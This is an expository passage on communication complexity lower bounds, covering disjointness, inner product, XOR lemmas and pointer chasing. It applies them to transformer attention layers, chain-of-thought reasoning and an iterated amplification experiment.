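Kalyanasundaram and Schnitger proved in 1987 that every randomised protocol for disjointness with small constant error needs a number of bits proportional to n. Iyer and Rao (2024) write in *XOR Lemmas for Communication via Marginal Information* that the 1987 proof used Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. Razborov found a much shorter proof based on Shannon's entropy, and in 2002 Bar-Yossef, Jayram, Kumar and Sivakumar recast the argument in terms of the information a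 transcript reveals.

These proofs depend on how the inputs are chosen. If Alice and Bob each mark every term by a fair coin flip, a long list almost certainly contains a conflict, so they can say there is one without communicating. Braverman describes a harder distribution. Each term is independently marked by neither party, only by Alice, or only by Bob, and then, half of the time, one random term is given both marks. Alice and Bob then have to distinguish a list with no conflicts from a list with exactly one.

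The information in a transcript is the average amount by which it reduces an observer's uncertainty, measured in bits. Learning the result of a fair coin flip provides one bit. For the proof, toss a coin for each term that everyone can see. If it lands heads, Bob leaves the term unmarked and Alice marks it or not by a private coin flip. If it lands tails, they swap roles. No term ever gets both marks, so the sets are always disjoint. The protocol must still work on every input, including those with a conflict, and this forces it to reveal something about each term:

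1. A transcript of c bits can provide at most c bits of information about the marks.
2. Once the visible coins have landed, the marks on different terms are independent. The information about all terms together is therefore at least the sum of the information about each term.
3. Choose any one term. Suppose Alice and Bob hold one bit each, u and v, and want to know whether both are 1, which is the AND of the two bits. They can put u and v at the chosen term, fill in all the others by the procedure above, and run the disjointness protocol. The visible coins determine who may mark each of the other terms, so they can do this without communicating. None of the other terms can conflict, so the sets have an item in common exactly when u and v are both 1.
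4. The disjointness protocol thus contains a protocol for AND at each of the n terms, with the same error probability. If every AND protocol reveals at least some fixed amount of information, the transcript must have at least n times that many bits.

It remains to show that no protocol can compute AND while revealing almost nothing. Let P_uv(m) be the probability of transcript m when the bits are u and v. Given the conversation so far, Alice's messages depend only on u and Bob's only on v, so for each m, P_uv(m) is a product of one factor that depends only on u and one that depends only on v. Hence P_00(m)·P_11(m) = P_01(m)·P_10(m) for every m, which is the randomised version of the rectangle property.

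The similarity of two distributions P and Q is the sum of √(P(m)·Q(m)) over all transcripts m. It is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they never produce the same transcript. By the product rule, P_00 and P_11 are exactly as similar as P_01 and P_10. The correct answers for 00 and 11 differ, so a protocol with a 1% error rate must usually produce different transcripts for them. Their similarity is therefore at most about 0.2, and so is that of P_01 and P_10. But if the transcript revealed nothing about a term, its distribution would be the same for 00, 01 and 10. A form of the triangle inequality shows that the amount revealed about a term is at least a quarter of one minus the similarity of P_01 and P_10. That is about 0.2 bits, so disjointness needs at least 0.2n bits with an error of at most 1%.

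The exact amount of communication is higher. Braverman reports that, as n grows and the permitted error shrinks towards zero, the best protocols need about 0.4827n bits. Randomness therefore saves about half the bits needed to send Alice's whole list, whereas for equality it saved nearly all of them. The figure comes from the best possible way to compute a single AND, in which both parties watch a clock run from 0 to 1. A party with a 0 picks a random moment in that interval and announces its 0 then, unless the other party has already spoken. A party with a 1 stays silent, so if nobody speaks before the end, both have a 1. A party with a 0 often hears the other's announcement first and so never has to reveal its own bit. No real protocol has a continuous clock, but a protocol whose clock has r ticks comes within an amount proportional to 1/r² of the minimum.

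### Inner product and discrepancy

A protocol for inner product needs about n bits even to do slightly better than guessing. A protocol's advantage is the probability that it is right minus the probability that it is wrong. Guessing has an advantage of 0, and a protocol that is right 51% of the time has an advantage of 0.02.

Write the function as a table with 2^n rows for Alice's lists and 2^n columns for Bob's, with +1 where the inner product is 0 and −1 where it is 1. In a rectangle where +1s and −1s nearly cancel, no single answer does much better than guessing. The discrepancy of the function is the largest imbalance in any rectangle, as a share of the whole table. Lindsey's lemma limits it: in a rectangle with p rows and q columns, the entries add up to at most √(p·q·2^n) in absolute value. The proof has three parts:

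- Any two different rows have the same entry in exactly half of the columns. To see this, take a position where Alice's two lists differ and flip Bob's bit there. Exactly one of the two entries changes sign, so the columns pair off. Multiplying the rows entry by entry and adding up the products therefore gives 0, while a row multiplied by itself gives 2^n.
- For each of the 2^n columns, add up the entries in the p chosen rows and square the total. When we multiply out the squares and add them over all columns, the products of different rows cancel and leave p·2^n.
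- The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that the sum of q numbers is at most √q times the square root of the sum of their squares. Applied to the totals of the q chosen columns, this gives √(q·p·2^n).

A rectangle has at most 2^n rows and 2^n columns, so its imbalance is at most 2^(3n/2), and the discrepancy is at most 2^(−n/2). A protocol that uses c bits, including the answer, divides the table into at most 2^c rectangles and gives one answer in each. On random inputs its advantage is therefore at most 2^c·2^(−n/2), so an advantage of α needs at least n/2 − log₂(1/α) bits.

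We can double this bound because the rectangles share the table's 4^n cells, so they cannot all be large. The sum of the square roots of their areas is at most √(2^c·4^n), so the advantage is at most 2^((c−n)/2). A protocol with advantage α therefore needs at least n − 2·log₂(1/α) bits. For n = 10,000 and answers that are right 51% of the time, the minimum is 9,989 bits. Shared coins don't help, because a randomised protocol is an average of deterministic ones, each of which is subject to the same limit on random inputs.

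Disjointness is easier than inner product at this level of reliability. Alice and Bob can use shared coins to pick one random position and exchange their two marks there. If both are 1, they answer "conflict". Otherwise they answer "disjoint" with probability slightly above one half. If that probability is chosen well, they are correct with probability at least 1/2 + 1/(4n − 2) on every input, using two bits of communication. With two bits, the advantage for inner product is exponentially small in n. The larger advantage for disjointness is also why discrepancy gives only a weak bound for it, and why an argument that counts information was needed in the proof above.

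### Why plain parity is easy and inner product is not

Plain parity and inner product are both the XOR of n small results, where XOR is 1 if the number of 1s is odd and 0 if it is even. In plain parity, each small result is xᵢ XOR yᵢ, which splits into a part that Alice knows and a part that Bob knows. In inner product, each small result is xᵢ AND yᵢ, so whether Alice's mark changes the result depends on whether Bob has a mark in the same place, and she can't summarise her marks in advance. Plain parity has two residual functions, while inner product has 2^n, because any two of Alice's lists that differ at some position give different answers when Bob marks only that position.

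Sherstov (2026), in *Optimal XOR Lemmas for Information Complexity*, considers the XOR of n independent copies of a yes-or-no question F(x, y) that has an answer for every pair of inputs. If F(x, y) can be written as a(x) XOR b(y), Alice and Bob need to reveal at most two bits to each other, however large n is. The paper proves that for every other F, the amount they must reveal grows in proportion to n.

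A designer can test whether F splits by comparing the four answers for any two versions of Alice's fragment and any two of Bob's. If the number of "yes" answers is even for every such choice, F splits into two parts, because F(x, y) equals F(x, y₀) XOR F(x₀, y) XOR F(x₀, y₀) for any fixed inputs x₀ and y₀. If some choice gives one or three "yes" answers, those four answers form an AND of two bits, up to swapping 0s and 1s, and the XOR of n such questions includes inner product as a special case. The test can mislead when some input pairs can never occur. Sherstov constructs a question of this kind that doesn't split, but the parties can still compute the XOR of n copies without error while revealing at most three bits.

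### Many separate questions at once

Factored cognition often combines the answers to many separate sub-questions, each of which depends on both halves of the input. If one sub-question needs C bits of communication, solving n of them one by one takes n·C bits. Theorists have asked whether solving them together can take fewer bits. Yu (2022) explains in *Strong XOR Lemma for Communication with Bounded Rounds* that a direct sum theorem shows that getting all n answers takes about n times the resources needed for one. An XOR lemma is the same kind of result for parties that need only the parity of the n answers. It is harder to prove because one bit reveals much less than n answers do.

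Information complexity is the least amount of information that the parties must reveal to each other about their inputs. Braverman proved that it has an exact direct sum, meaning that n independent copies of a problem require exactly n times as much as one. Communication complexity does not always scale this way. Ganor, Kol and Raz constructed a function whose information complexity is exponentially smaller than its communication complexity. Since the communication per copy approaches the information complexity as the number of copies grows, solving many copies of that function together takes far less communication than solving them separately. This is possible because a long conversation can reveal little information, and parties who hold many such conversations at once can compress them.

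Computing the XOR also requires more accurate sub-answers. The previous section showed that the parity of many reports is close to random unless each report is extremely reliable, so n sub-answers must each have an error of about 1/n. Parties who work on all the copies together might try to avoid this requirement, for example by making their mistakes coincide. Sawettamalya and Yu (2024), in *Strong XOR Lemma for Information Complexity*, proved that they mostly cannot, but their bound was useful only if n was large compared with the length of the inputs. Sherstov removes that restriction. For every F that does not split, the XOR of n copies with error ε requires, up to a constant factor, n times the information that a single copy requires with error ε/n.

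Results for communication are weaker:

- For protocols without errors, Iyer and Rao (2024), in *An XOR Lemma for Deterministic Communication Complexity*, show that if the table for the XOR of n copies contains a rectangle of 2^k cells with only one answer, then the table for a single copy contains one with at least 2^(k/n − 2) cells. A cheap protocol for the XOR would have to produce large rectangles, and these would make a single copy cheap too. Vaidyanathan (2025), in *Improved XOR Lemmas for Communication Complexity*, obtains a lower bound proportional to n·√C for large enough C.
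- For randomised protocols with any number of rounds, the marginal-information paper by Iyer and Rao proves that about C·√n bits, reduced by a logarithmic factor, still leave an advantage that is exponentially small in n.
- For randomised protocols with a fixed number of rounds, Yu proves the full n·C up to a constant factor, again even for an exponentially small advantage. The constant becomes much worse as the number of rounds increases.

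So parties who solve many sub-questions together may save some communication, but the total must still grow at least as fast as √n, up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of sub-questions. Vaidyanathan extends the deterministic result to other ways of combining n sub-answers. The bound is then √C times the smaller of the combining function's polynomial degree and its sensitivity, which is the largest number of sub-answers that could each reverse the final answer on their own. For parity, both measures equal n, the maximum.

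Results about a tiny advantage over random guessing hold for communication but not for information. Suppose Alice reveals all her inputs with probability 2^(1−n), and otherwise both parties output a shared random bit. They are right with probability 1/2 + 2^(−n), and on average they reveal almost nothing. But communication complexity measures the length of the longest possible conversation, which still contains all of Alice's inputs.

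### More than two workers

In disjointness with w workers, each worker holds a subset of the same n items, and the question is whether any item is in every subset. For example, w departments each list the suppliers they would accept, and a coordinator wants to know whether any supplier is on every list. The workers exchange messages only with the coordinator, and no worker sees what the others send.

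The departments could all send their full lists, which takes n·w bits. The coordinator could instead go through the suppliers one at a time, asking departments in turn until one says no. This is quick if most departments reject most suppliers, but if exactly one department rejects each supplier, the coordinator has to ask about half the departments on average to find it. *Tight Bounds for Set Disjointness in the Message Passing Model* (Braverman, Ellen and colleagues, 2013) proves that when w is at least proportional to log n, no protocol does substantially better than sending the full lists. Every protocol needs a total number of bits at least proportional to n·w, even if it is allowed a constant probability of error.

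A cut that separates one worker from all the others is not enough to prove this, because it shows only that each worker has some input on which about n bits pass between that worker and the coordinator. The worst input for one worker might be easy for the rest. Braverman and colleagues add what the coordinator learns from the workers to what the workers learn from the coordinator, since either amount can be small on its own. If every worker sends a full list, the workers learn nothing. If the coordinator asks about one supplier at a time, it may learn little, but each worker it asks learns that all the earlier ones accepted the supplier, and the coordinator has to send that information to each worker separately.

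If the workers could write on a board that everyone reads, they would need to write at most on the order of n·log w bits in total when there are no more workers than items, because one entry naming a department that rejects a supplier would rule out that supplier for everyone. With private messages, adding departments adds lists without shortening any of them, and the average worker exchanges a number of bits proportional to n however many workers there are.

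### Small sets and rough estimates

One obvious reply is that real contracts do not mark half of all possible terms. If Alice and Bob have marked at most s terms each, with s much smaller than n, Håstad and Wigderson's protocol decides disjointness with a number of bits proportional to s. The length of the list does not matter. The protocol uses a shared sequence of random sets, each of which contains every term on the list with probability one half:

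1. Alice looks for the first random set that contains all s of her terms. Each random set does so with probability 2^(−s), so its position in the sequence is typically around 2^s and takes about s bits to send.
2. Bob discards all of his terms that are not in that random set. He never discards a term that Alice also has, but each of his other terms has a 50% chance of going. If there is no conflict, he is left with about s/2.
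3. Bob does the same for his remaining terms, which takes about s/2 bits, and Alice discards about half of hers.
4. They continue in turn. If either runs out of terms, the sets are disjoint. If terms remain after an agreed number of bits, they report a conflict.

The message lengths total about s + 2·(s/2 + s/4 + …) = 3s bits. This is close to optimal, since Braverman gives the exact number of bits needed for small error as (2/ln 2)·s, or about 2.9s. The lower bound for a full list therefore applies only if the number of marks is comparable with the size of the list. A reviewer's list of concrete obligations may well be short enough for this to help. It helps less when conflicts depend on combinations of clauses, because the list then needs an entry for every combination, and one half of a contract may require marking many of them.

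Another reply is that an estimate may be good enough. If 1% of the terms conflict, a shared random sample of 200 positions includes at least one conflict 87% of the time. More generally, Alice and Bob can estimate the Hamming distance between two texts, the number of positions where they differ, by comparing random positions. To get within εn of the true distance, they need about 1/ε² positions, so moderate accuracy takes little communication however long the texts are.

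Estimating Hamming distance with high accuracy requires a lot of communication. The gap-Hamming problem asks whether the distance between two n-bit strings is below n/2 − √n or above n/2 + √n, and any answer is acceptable in between. Sampling needs about n positions to achieve this accuracy, and early lower bounds did not rule out a better protocol with many rounds. Brody, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2009), in *Better Gap-Hamming Lower Bounds via Better Round Elimination*, proved that a protocol with r rounds must include a message of at least about n/(r²·log r) bits, which is a weak bound when r is large. Chakrabarti and Regev (2010), in *An Optimal Lower Bound on the Communication Complexity of Gap-Hamming-Distance*, proved a bound proportional to n for any number of rounds. *Lower bounds on information complexity via zero-communication protocols and applications* (2012) proves the same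 bound for the information a protocol reveals.

Chakrabarti and Regev note that, without randomness, the parties must exchange a number of bits proportional to n even for a rough estimate, where the gap is a constant fraction of n.

### An example with 10,000 terms and 200-bit messages

Suppose the list has 10,000 terms and each message can hold at most 200 bits, roughly a short sentence in plain text. The table gives the minimum number of bits that must pass between the two halves of the contract and the number of full messages needed to carry them.

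| Question | Bits between the halves | 200-bit messages |
|---|---|---|
| Plain parity of all marks | 1 | 1 |
| Disjointness, no errors | 10,000 | 50 |
| Disjointness, at most 1% error | more than 2,000 | at least 11 |
| Inner product, right 51% of the time | 9,989 | 50 |

Braverman's constant suggests that disjointness with almost no error requires about 4,800 bits, or 25 messages. If each half has marks on only 50 terms, about 150 bits are enough, sent in several short messages. Alice would need 450 bits to list her 50 terms in full.

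Suppose Alice may send only one 200-bit message, after which Bob must answer. For disjointness, the information bound implies that on some inputs they are right at most about 70% of the time. For inner product, their advantage on random inputs is below 2^(−4,899). To estimate the Hamming distance, Bob can compare 200 random positions, which gives a typical error of about 350 positions. The estimate easily distinguishes a distance of 2,000 from one of 5,000 but cannot distinguish 4,900 from 5,100.

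More workers can carry the messages in parallel. Suppose 50 workers hold Alice's half and 50 hold Bob's, with 200 terms each. Every worker on Alice's side can send its entire fragment to the worker on Bob's side who holds the same terms. They send all 50 messages at the same time, each receiving worker compares two fragments, and one-bit reports are enough after that, for both inner product and disjointness. This reaches the minimum of 50 messages, but only because the workers have copied all of Alice's half to Bob's side, which a designer who could re-pair the input would have avoided. A helper who had read both halves could show that there is a conflict by naming one term, which takes 14 bits, but could not show in the same way that there is none.

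## Pointer chasing: questions whose next step depends on the last answer

Disjointness takes a lot of communication because a conflict could be at any of n positions. In pointer chasing, only a few entries affect the answer, but neither party knows which ones until the other has spoken. Suppose Alice and Bob each keep an archive of n numbered letters. Each of Alice's letters refers to one of Bob's, and each of Bob's refers to one of Alice's. They start at Alice's letter 1, follow k references, and want to know whether the number of the letter they reach is odd or even.

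Alice holds a table f_A that maps each number from 1 to n to a number in the same range, and Bob holds another such table, f_B. The chain starts at p₀ = 1 and continues with p₁ = f_A(p₀), p₂ = f_B(p₁), p₃ = f_A(p₂) and so on up to p_k. For example, suppose n = 4, Alice's table is 3, 1, 4, 2 and Bob's is 4, 1, 2, 3. Then f_A(1) = 3, f_B(3) = 2 and f_A(2) = 1, so after three links p₃ = 1 and the answer is "odd".

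Alice and Bob can take turns announcing the links. Alice sends p₁, Bob looks it up and replies with p₂, and they continue for k rounds of log₂ n bits each. With about a million letters in each archive (n = 2^20) and ten links, they send ten messages of 20 bits, or 200 bits in total. The two tables together contain about 42 million bits, so the parties use only a tiny fraction of their data.

### One round fewer

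Suppose Alice and Bob may use only nine rounds for the ten links, and the answer must still be readable from their messages. One of them then has to describe a link before knowing which link the chain will use. *Gadgetless Lifting Beats Round Elimination* (Mao, Yang and Zhang, 2024) mentions a simple way to do this. Bob adds the parity of every entry in his table to one of his earlier messages. When Alice announces p₉, the messages already contain the parity of f_B(p₉), so Bob doesn't need the last round. The list of parities takes n bits, so saving one round increases the communication from 200 bits to more than a million. If an error rate of one third is acceptable, Bob can send the parities of a random third of his entries, and Alice and Bob guess when entry p₉ is outside that third. This still takes about 350,000 bits.

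In 1991, Nisan and Wigderson found a method that uses less communication for long chains. Alice and Bob use shared coins to pick 10n/k positions, publish their table entries at those positions, and then follow the chain as before. Each link has a 10/k chance of landing on a published entry, so a chain of k links will almost certainly land on one. A chain that keeps revisiting the same entries also saves rounds, because the parties have already announced them. Whoever reaches a published entry already knows the other party's next link and can skip an exchange. The total is on the order of (n/k + k)·log n bits. For 1,000 links in our archives, this is about 440,000 bits, compared with 20,000 if all the rounds are available. The method doesn't help with ten links, because 10n/k is then the whole table.

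The same choice arises whenever a decomposition's sub-questions depend on one another. A parent that reads each answer before writing the next question can use as many rounds as the chain needs. If the parent must write all its questions at once, it has to ask about every entry the chain might reach. The next section reports tests of such chains on several language models.

### Why an early message must cover every link

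Suppose there are two links, and Bob must speak first and Alice must then answer. Bob does not know p₁, so his message must let Alice find the parity of f_B(p₁) for every p₁ she might have. His possible tables give 2^n residual functions, one for each list of n parities, so by the counting rule he needs n bits. If his table is random and he sends only n/100 bits, Alice learns on average at most a hundredth of a bit about the parity she needs.

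For longer chains, the proof shows that a short premature message might as well not have been sent. Viola (2025), in *Communication complexity of pointer chasing via the fixed-set lemma*, does this in one page. His version allows enough rounds but has the wrong party speak first, which has much the same effect as removing a round. Suppose Bob speaks first although the chain starts in Alice's table, and the whole conversation is to take at most n/8 bits:

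1. Bob's first message has t bits. Keep only those of his possible tables that lead to the most common message, which are at least a 2^(−t) share of all tables.
2. In the tables that remain, some entries may have become predictable, meaning that some value has probability 2/n or more, compared with 1/n at the start. Fix each of these entries at its most likely value and discard the tables that differ. Leaving the fixed entries out of the count, each such step at least doubles the share of tables that remain. A share cannot exceed 1, so t bits can make at most t entries predictable, and the same accounting over the whole conversation keeps the number of fixed entries at or below n/4.
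3. Alice's first link is still unpredictable, so each landing place has probability below 2/n. It therefore lands on a fixed entry at most half of the time. Suppose it lands on one of the others, about which Bob's message revealed almost nothing.
4. The remaining problem has one link fewer and one message fewer, and again the wrong party speaks first. Repeat the steps until no messages are left. One party must then state a bit of an entry that it cannot predict, and it is wrong on at least one input.

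Deterministic protocols therefore need at least about n/8 bits however long the chain is, or 131,000 bits in our example. Randomised protocols can use fewer bits on long chains. If each party publishes n/k entries, every link is another chance to reach a published entry, so the number of bits needed falls to the order of n/k.

### From Nisan and Wigderson to gadgetless lifting

Papadimitriou and Sipser introduced pointer chasing in 1982 and showed that following two links takes exponentially more communication in one round than in two. Nisan and Wigderson proved a lower bound on the order of n − k·log n for deterministic protocols that follow k links in k − 1 rounds. Their bound for protocols that are right two thirds of the time on random tables was only n/k² − k·log n, and Yehudayoff improved it to n/k − k·log n in 2020.

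These bounds subtract k·log n because of how they are proved. The proofs remove rounds one at a time, giving an observer the earlier pointers as well as the messages, and must then subtract the information in those pointers. For n = 2^20 and ten links, this removes 200 bits from about 105,000, which hardly matters. With more than about 230 links, the subtracted term exceeds n/k, so the bound is negative and therefore trivial.

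Mao and colleagues removed the loss and proved a bound of the order of n/k + k. The lifting technique turns a bound for simple, structured protocols into one for all protocols, but it normally works only for functions built from many copies of a small component called a gadget. Pointer chasing has no such structure, so they instead showed that any protocol can be simulated by one in which all useful shared information concerns individual table entries, like the entries that Nisan and Wigderson's parties publish. They then bounded what those simpler protocols can do.

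The new bound was still a factor of log n below Nisan and Wigderson's protocol, and Mao and colleagues conjectured that a better protocol would close the gap. For chains shorter than log n, including our ten links (log₂ n is 20), the list of parities is already such a protocol. For much longer chains, Fischer, Oshman and colleagues showed in *Pointer Chasing with Unlimited Interaction* (2025) that the conjecture is false. They proved that any randomised protocol with a small enough constant error needs on the order of k·log(n/k) bits, however many rounds it uses. If k is a fixed power of n between √n and n, this is proportional to k·log n, so no such protocol can remove the factor of log n.

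Their proof turns another problem into a chain. Bob holds m rows of r bits, Alice picks one position in each row, and they want to know whether any picked bit is 1. This is known to require on the order of m·log r bits of communication. A chain can check the rows in order: Alice's link leads to her picked position, and Bob's link from there leads to the next row if his bit is 0 and to a permanent "yes" if it is 1. Random tables would not have worked, because a chain through them typically starts to repeat after about √n links, or about 1,000 in our archives, and the parties then have nothing new to send.

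Fischer and colleagues also point out that the "+ k" in the 2024 bound depends on requiring protocols to use exactly k − 1 rounds. If a protocol may use fewer, the same method gives only n/k. The table shows the figures for 2^20 entries and ten links. The theorems behind the last two rows leave the constant factor unspecified.

| Rounds | What the figure is | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Cost of announcing each link | 200 |
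| 9 | Cost of adding a list of parities | about 1,050,000 |
| 9 | Minimum without errors (Viola) | about 131,000 |
| 9 | Minimum with errors up to 1/3 (Mao and colleagues) | order of 105,000 |
| Any number | Minimum with a small constant error (Fischer and colleagues) | order of 170 |

### Following one item or composing whole tables

Instead of following one item, workers can combine whole tables by the tree method for running totals. If one table takes 5 to 8 and the next takes 8 to 2, the combined table takes 5 to 2. Suppose 1,024 workers each hold a different table with 2^20 entries, and the chain passes through all of them:

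| | Follow one item | Combine whole tables |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in sequence | 1,024 | 10 |
| Bits per message | 20 | about 21 million |
| Total bits | about 20,000 | about 43 billion |

Viola's bound shows that some large increase is unavoidable if errors are not allowed. If a cut separates the workers with odd-numbered tables from the rest, and there are too few exchanges to follow the chain link by link, at least 131,000 bits must cross the cut. The tree method sends far more than that, so the bound does not rule out methods that send fewer bits.

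Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, tested iterated amplification on a small problem of this kind. Iterated amplification is their name for the level-by-level training of HCH, with an expert in the role of the person. In the problem, which they called permutation powering, the input is a permutation σ of 64 elements, a table in which every element appears exactly once as a value. The task is to find σ^k(x), the element reached by applying σ to x k times, for k below 64. The decomposition halves the exponent: σ^(2k)(x) = σ^k(σ^k(x)), with one extra application of σ if the exponent is odd.

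To find σ^12(x), for example, the expert asks for σ^6(x), gets an answer y, and then asks for σ^6(y). It cannot write the second question until it has the answer to the first. For k = 63, the tree of questions is only about five levels deep, but working through it still takes 63 sequential lookups. Each question contains a six-bit element and a six-bit exponent, and each answer is six bits. Repeatedly squaring the whole permutation gives σ², σ⁴, and so on up to σ^32 in five steps, with tables of 64 × 6 = 384 bits. Whole tables of this size would be short enough to send easily, so the experiment did little to test limits on message length.

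A short program stood in for the human expert. It could look up σ(x) directly but had to pass other sub-questions to the model in training. A second model learned to imitate the program's choices, so this task needed only about 7,000 calls to the program. The main model then learned to predict the answers that the imitator reached with the main model's help. Training began with permutations of eight elements and moved to larger ones whenever the main model's accuracy reached 85%.

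The model trained with amplification learned permutation powering and four other algorithmic tasks with at worst a modest slowdown compared with training on correct answers. Amplification also took about twice as much computation per question, but it needed only tens of thousands of example decompositions, compared with tens of millions of answers for the other method. The model learned small powers before larger ones. Accuracy fell slightly from one level to the next, because a correct answer at one level requires several correct answers at the level below.

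The finished model processed all 64 entries at once in a six-layer network, and three further layers produced the answer, so it did not work as a tree of separate workers. Such a network could in principle square the whole table from one layer to the next, since it keeps a vector for every entry. Christiano and colleagues note that the model may solve the task in a completely different way from the decomposition used to train it. The experiment shows that short dependent questions can supply a training signal for a long chain, but not that workers with private fragments could answer without the sequential lookups. Christiano and colleagues also say that it provides no evidence about whether people can decompose real problems, since a program did the decomposing.

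### Attention heads as a narrow interface

The model in that experiment was a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. A transformer divides its work among the tokens (words or parts of words) in the prompt, keeping one vector for each and updating the vectors layer by layer. Information passes between positions only through attention heads. For each position, a head gives a weight to every position it can access and returns the weighted average of their vectors.

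This average limits how much information one part of the prompt can pass to another. For each head, the tokens that list a table of facts contribute a weighted sum of vectors, which is d numbers, and the sum of their weights, which is one more number. With H heads and p bits per number, the contribution is H(d + 1)p bits, regardless of the table's size. For a layer with 32 heads, d = 128 and 16-bit numbers, that is 66,048 bits.

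Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, turn this into a lower bound for a single layer. The task is to combine two facts from the prompt. For example, given that Frédéric Chopin's father was Nicolas Chopin and that Nicolas Chopin was born on April 15, 1771, the model should give the birthday of Frédéric's father. In general, the prompt lists a function g, then a function f, and the model must find f(g(x)) for a given x.

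In the proof, Faye holds f, Grace holds g and Xavier holds x. Faye and Grace also know x, but they can send messages only to Xavier. The proof doesn't count Grace's messages, so we can assume she tells Xavier g(x). Faye does not know g(x), so her message has to let Xavier find any entry of f he might need. Each of the n^n possible tables f gives a different residual function, so by the counting rule she needs at least n·log₂ n bits.

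The three could use a transformer layer to compute the answer with little communication. For each head, Faye computes the weighted sum of her tokens and their total weight. She sends these to Xavier in H(d + 1)p bits, and Grace does the same. Xavier adds his own sums and weights, divides each head's sum by its total weight, and completes the layer's computation. If H(d + 1)p is below n·log₂ n, this contradicts the bound in the previous paragraph, so no such layer can always be right.

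With the 66,048 bits above, the limit takes effect at about 5,300 entries. For 10,000 entries and random functions, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least 17%. Faye could bring it down to about 50% by sending as many entries as fit, so the error rate for the best possible message is between 17% and about 50%. Peng and colleagues add that the proof hardly depends on g. The theorem even covers "where was Einstein born?" after a long list of birthplaces, if one layer has to produce the answer at the last token and that token does not itself contain the name.

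### L layers and L + 1 layers

The argument fails with a second layer, because Xavier can then in effect send g(x) back to Faye by using it to set the weights of the next heads. For deeper transformers, Peng and colleagues had to rely on an unproved conjecture about computer memory. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) gave the first proof for several layers that needs no conjecture. The proof applies to decoder-only transformers, in which each position receives information only from the positions before it. Most large language models are decoder-only.

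The task applies L functions in sequence. The prompt lists them in reverse order of use, then gives a starting item, and ends with a query. With two functions, the prompt contains z₂, z₁, the starting item i₀, and the query w, in that order. The model must compute i₁ = z₁(i₀) and then z₂(w, i₁). Three layers are enough because the last position can make one lookup per layer, first for i₀, then for i₁, and then for the answer.

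Two layers would suffice only if other positions in the prompt did part of the computation in advance. The positions that list z₂ can't do this because z₁ comes later, and they can't attend to it. The positions that list z₁ can attend to z₂, so each could copy the entry of z₂ to which it leads. But that entry also depends on w, which comes last, so each position would have to copy an entry for every possible w. Chen and colleagues choose the table sizes so that there are far too many entries to copy. Repeating this reasoning for each layer leads to their theorem. L layers fail on L functions if the product Hdp is at most n^(2^(−4L)), where n is the prompt length, while L + 1 layers succeed with heads whose size grows only like a power of log n.

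The proof treats the functions, the starting item and the query as separate players. In each layer, every player receives a message from each player before it in the prompt, with 2Hdp bits for each token the receiver holds. Earlier players remember nothing of what later players told them, just as early positions in a decoder are unaffected by later ones. Layer by layer, the proof constructs a large set of possible tables that produce identical messages for a large set of possible later inputs. After L layers, the set still contains two versions of z_L that give different answers, and the player who must answer cannot distinguish them.

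The prompt order is essential. An encoder, in which every position can attend to every other, can solve the same task with a number of layers proportional to log L, much as the tree method combines tables in pairs.

The exponent is so small that the theorem is purely asymptotic. For L = 2 it is 1/256, and a million raised to that power is about 1.06, so the theorem excludes no actual model at a prompt length of a million tokens. With the layer described above, Hdp is 65,536, and the theorem would apply only to prompts of at least 2^4096 tokens. The theorem does show that, for any fixed head size, L layers eventually fail as the prompt grows, while L + 1 layers with only slightly larger heads succeed.

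In *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention*, Ye, He and colleagues (2026) extend the result to models that mix ordinary attention with linear attention, which takes less computation and which some recent models use in most of their layers. A linear attention layer reads the prompt from left to right and keeps a running summary of fixed size, like the reader with notes in the section on equality. They prove that L − 1 ordinary layers fail on L functions even if each is followed by 2^(3L²) linear layers. For L = 2, that is one ordinary layer and 4,096 linear ones. The condition on Hdp is even stricter than in the original theorem, with an exponent of 1/1,024 for L = 2. They say the practical implications still need testing.

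They also study sparse attention, which compresses each block of B tokens into one vector and reads in full only the blocks that look most relevant. The one-layer task is to decide, for each number in a list, whether it and an earlier number sum to a multiple of a given M. Ordinary attention can do this with one head and d = 3. Sparse attention needs Hdp to grow in proportion to B·log n, because each block's vector has to encode which numbers the block contains.

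### Writing down intermediate steps

All these bounds assume that the model must answer at once. With chain of thought, the model first writes out intermediate results, and every item it writes becomes a new token. When it writes "Nicolas Chopin", the next position can use that name to look up the birthday, so the model is following the k-round protocol, which needs little communication. Chen and colleagues show that a single small layer can solve their task with L written steps, although L layers without written steps cannot.

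Writing out intermediate steps removes the limit on message size, but the model must still follow the chain in order. Peng and colleagues prove that, for long enough chains of compositions, one layer needs a number of written steps that grows at least like √(n/(Hdp)). In the proof, Alice and Bob each hold half of the table and simulate the layer by exchanging weighted sums for each token it writes. Each written step takes two rounds and 2H(d + 1)p bits. If the model writes too few steps, their protocol solves pointer chasing in too few rounds, and the n/k bound applies.

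This bound also requires enormous inputs. The proof uses a chain of √(n/(Hdp))/100 links, which for the layer above is less than one link until the table has more than 650 million entries. The version of the n/k bound it uses, n/(2000k) − 2k·log₂ n, is negative for 2^20 entries and ten links. So the theorem doesn't give a minimum number of steps that an existing model must write.

### What happens in trained models

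A model may fail on a short chain for reasons other than the communication bound. Peng and colleagues include examples, which they present as anecdotal, of language models making mistakes with small sets of facts. A genealogy of 40 people takes only about 213 bits to describe fully, so even one layer with a 66,048-bit interface could hold all of it. The communication bound therefore cannot explain an error on such a prompt.

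Real tables may also be easier than random ones. If everyone on a list was born in the same city, Faye needs to send only one name. More generally, Peng and colleagues note that the entropy of f would replace n·log n in the bound. The bounds also cover only facts the model must read from its prompt. Birthdays it learned in training are stored in its weights and do not have to pass through attention from other tokens.

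Two facts also suggest that trained models will do worse than the bounds allow. Faye and Grace can encode their tables however they like, but an attention head can send only weighted sums, which Peng and colleagues describe as a very poor way to encode n separate values. And a proof that L + 1 layers are enough shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, come closer to what models learn by studying when a transformer that learned a task on short inputs will also succeed on longer ones. They consider an idealized training procedure that fits the task perfectly on inputs up to half the maximum length and prefers simple solutions. They prove that this procedure eventually succeeds at the full length if a single algorithm of a restricted kind works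 at all lengths. In such an algorithm, a head may choose positions by their content, by a repeating pattern, or by closeness to the current position, but not by an arbitrary rule about distant positions.

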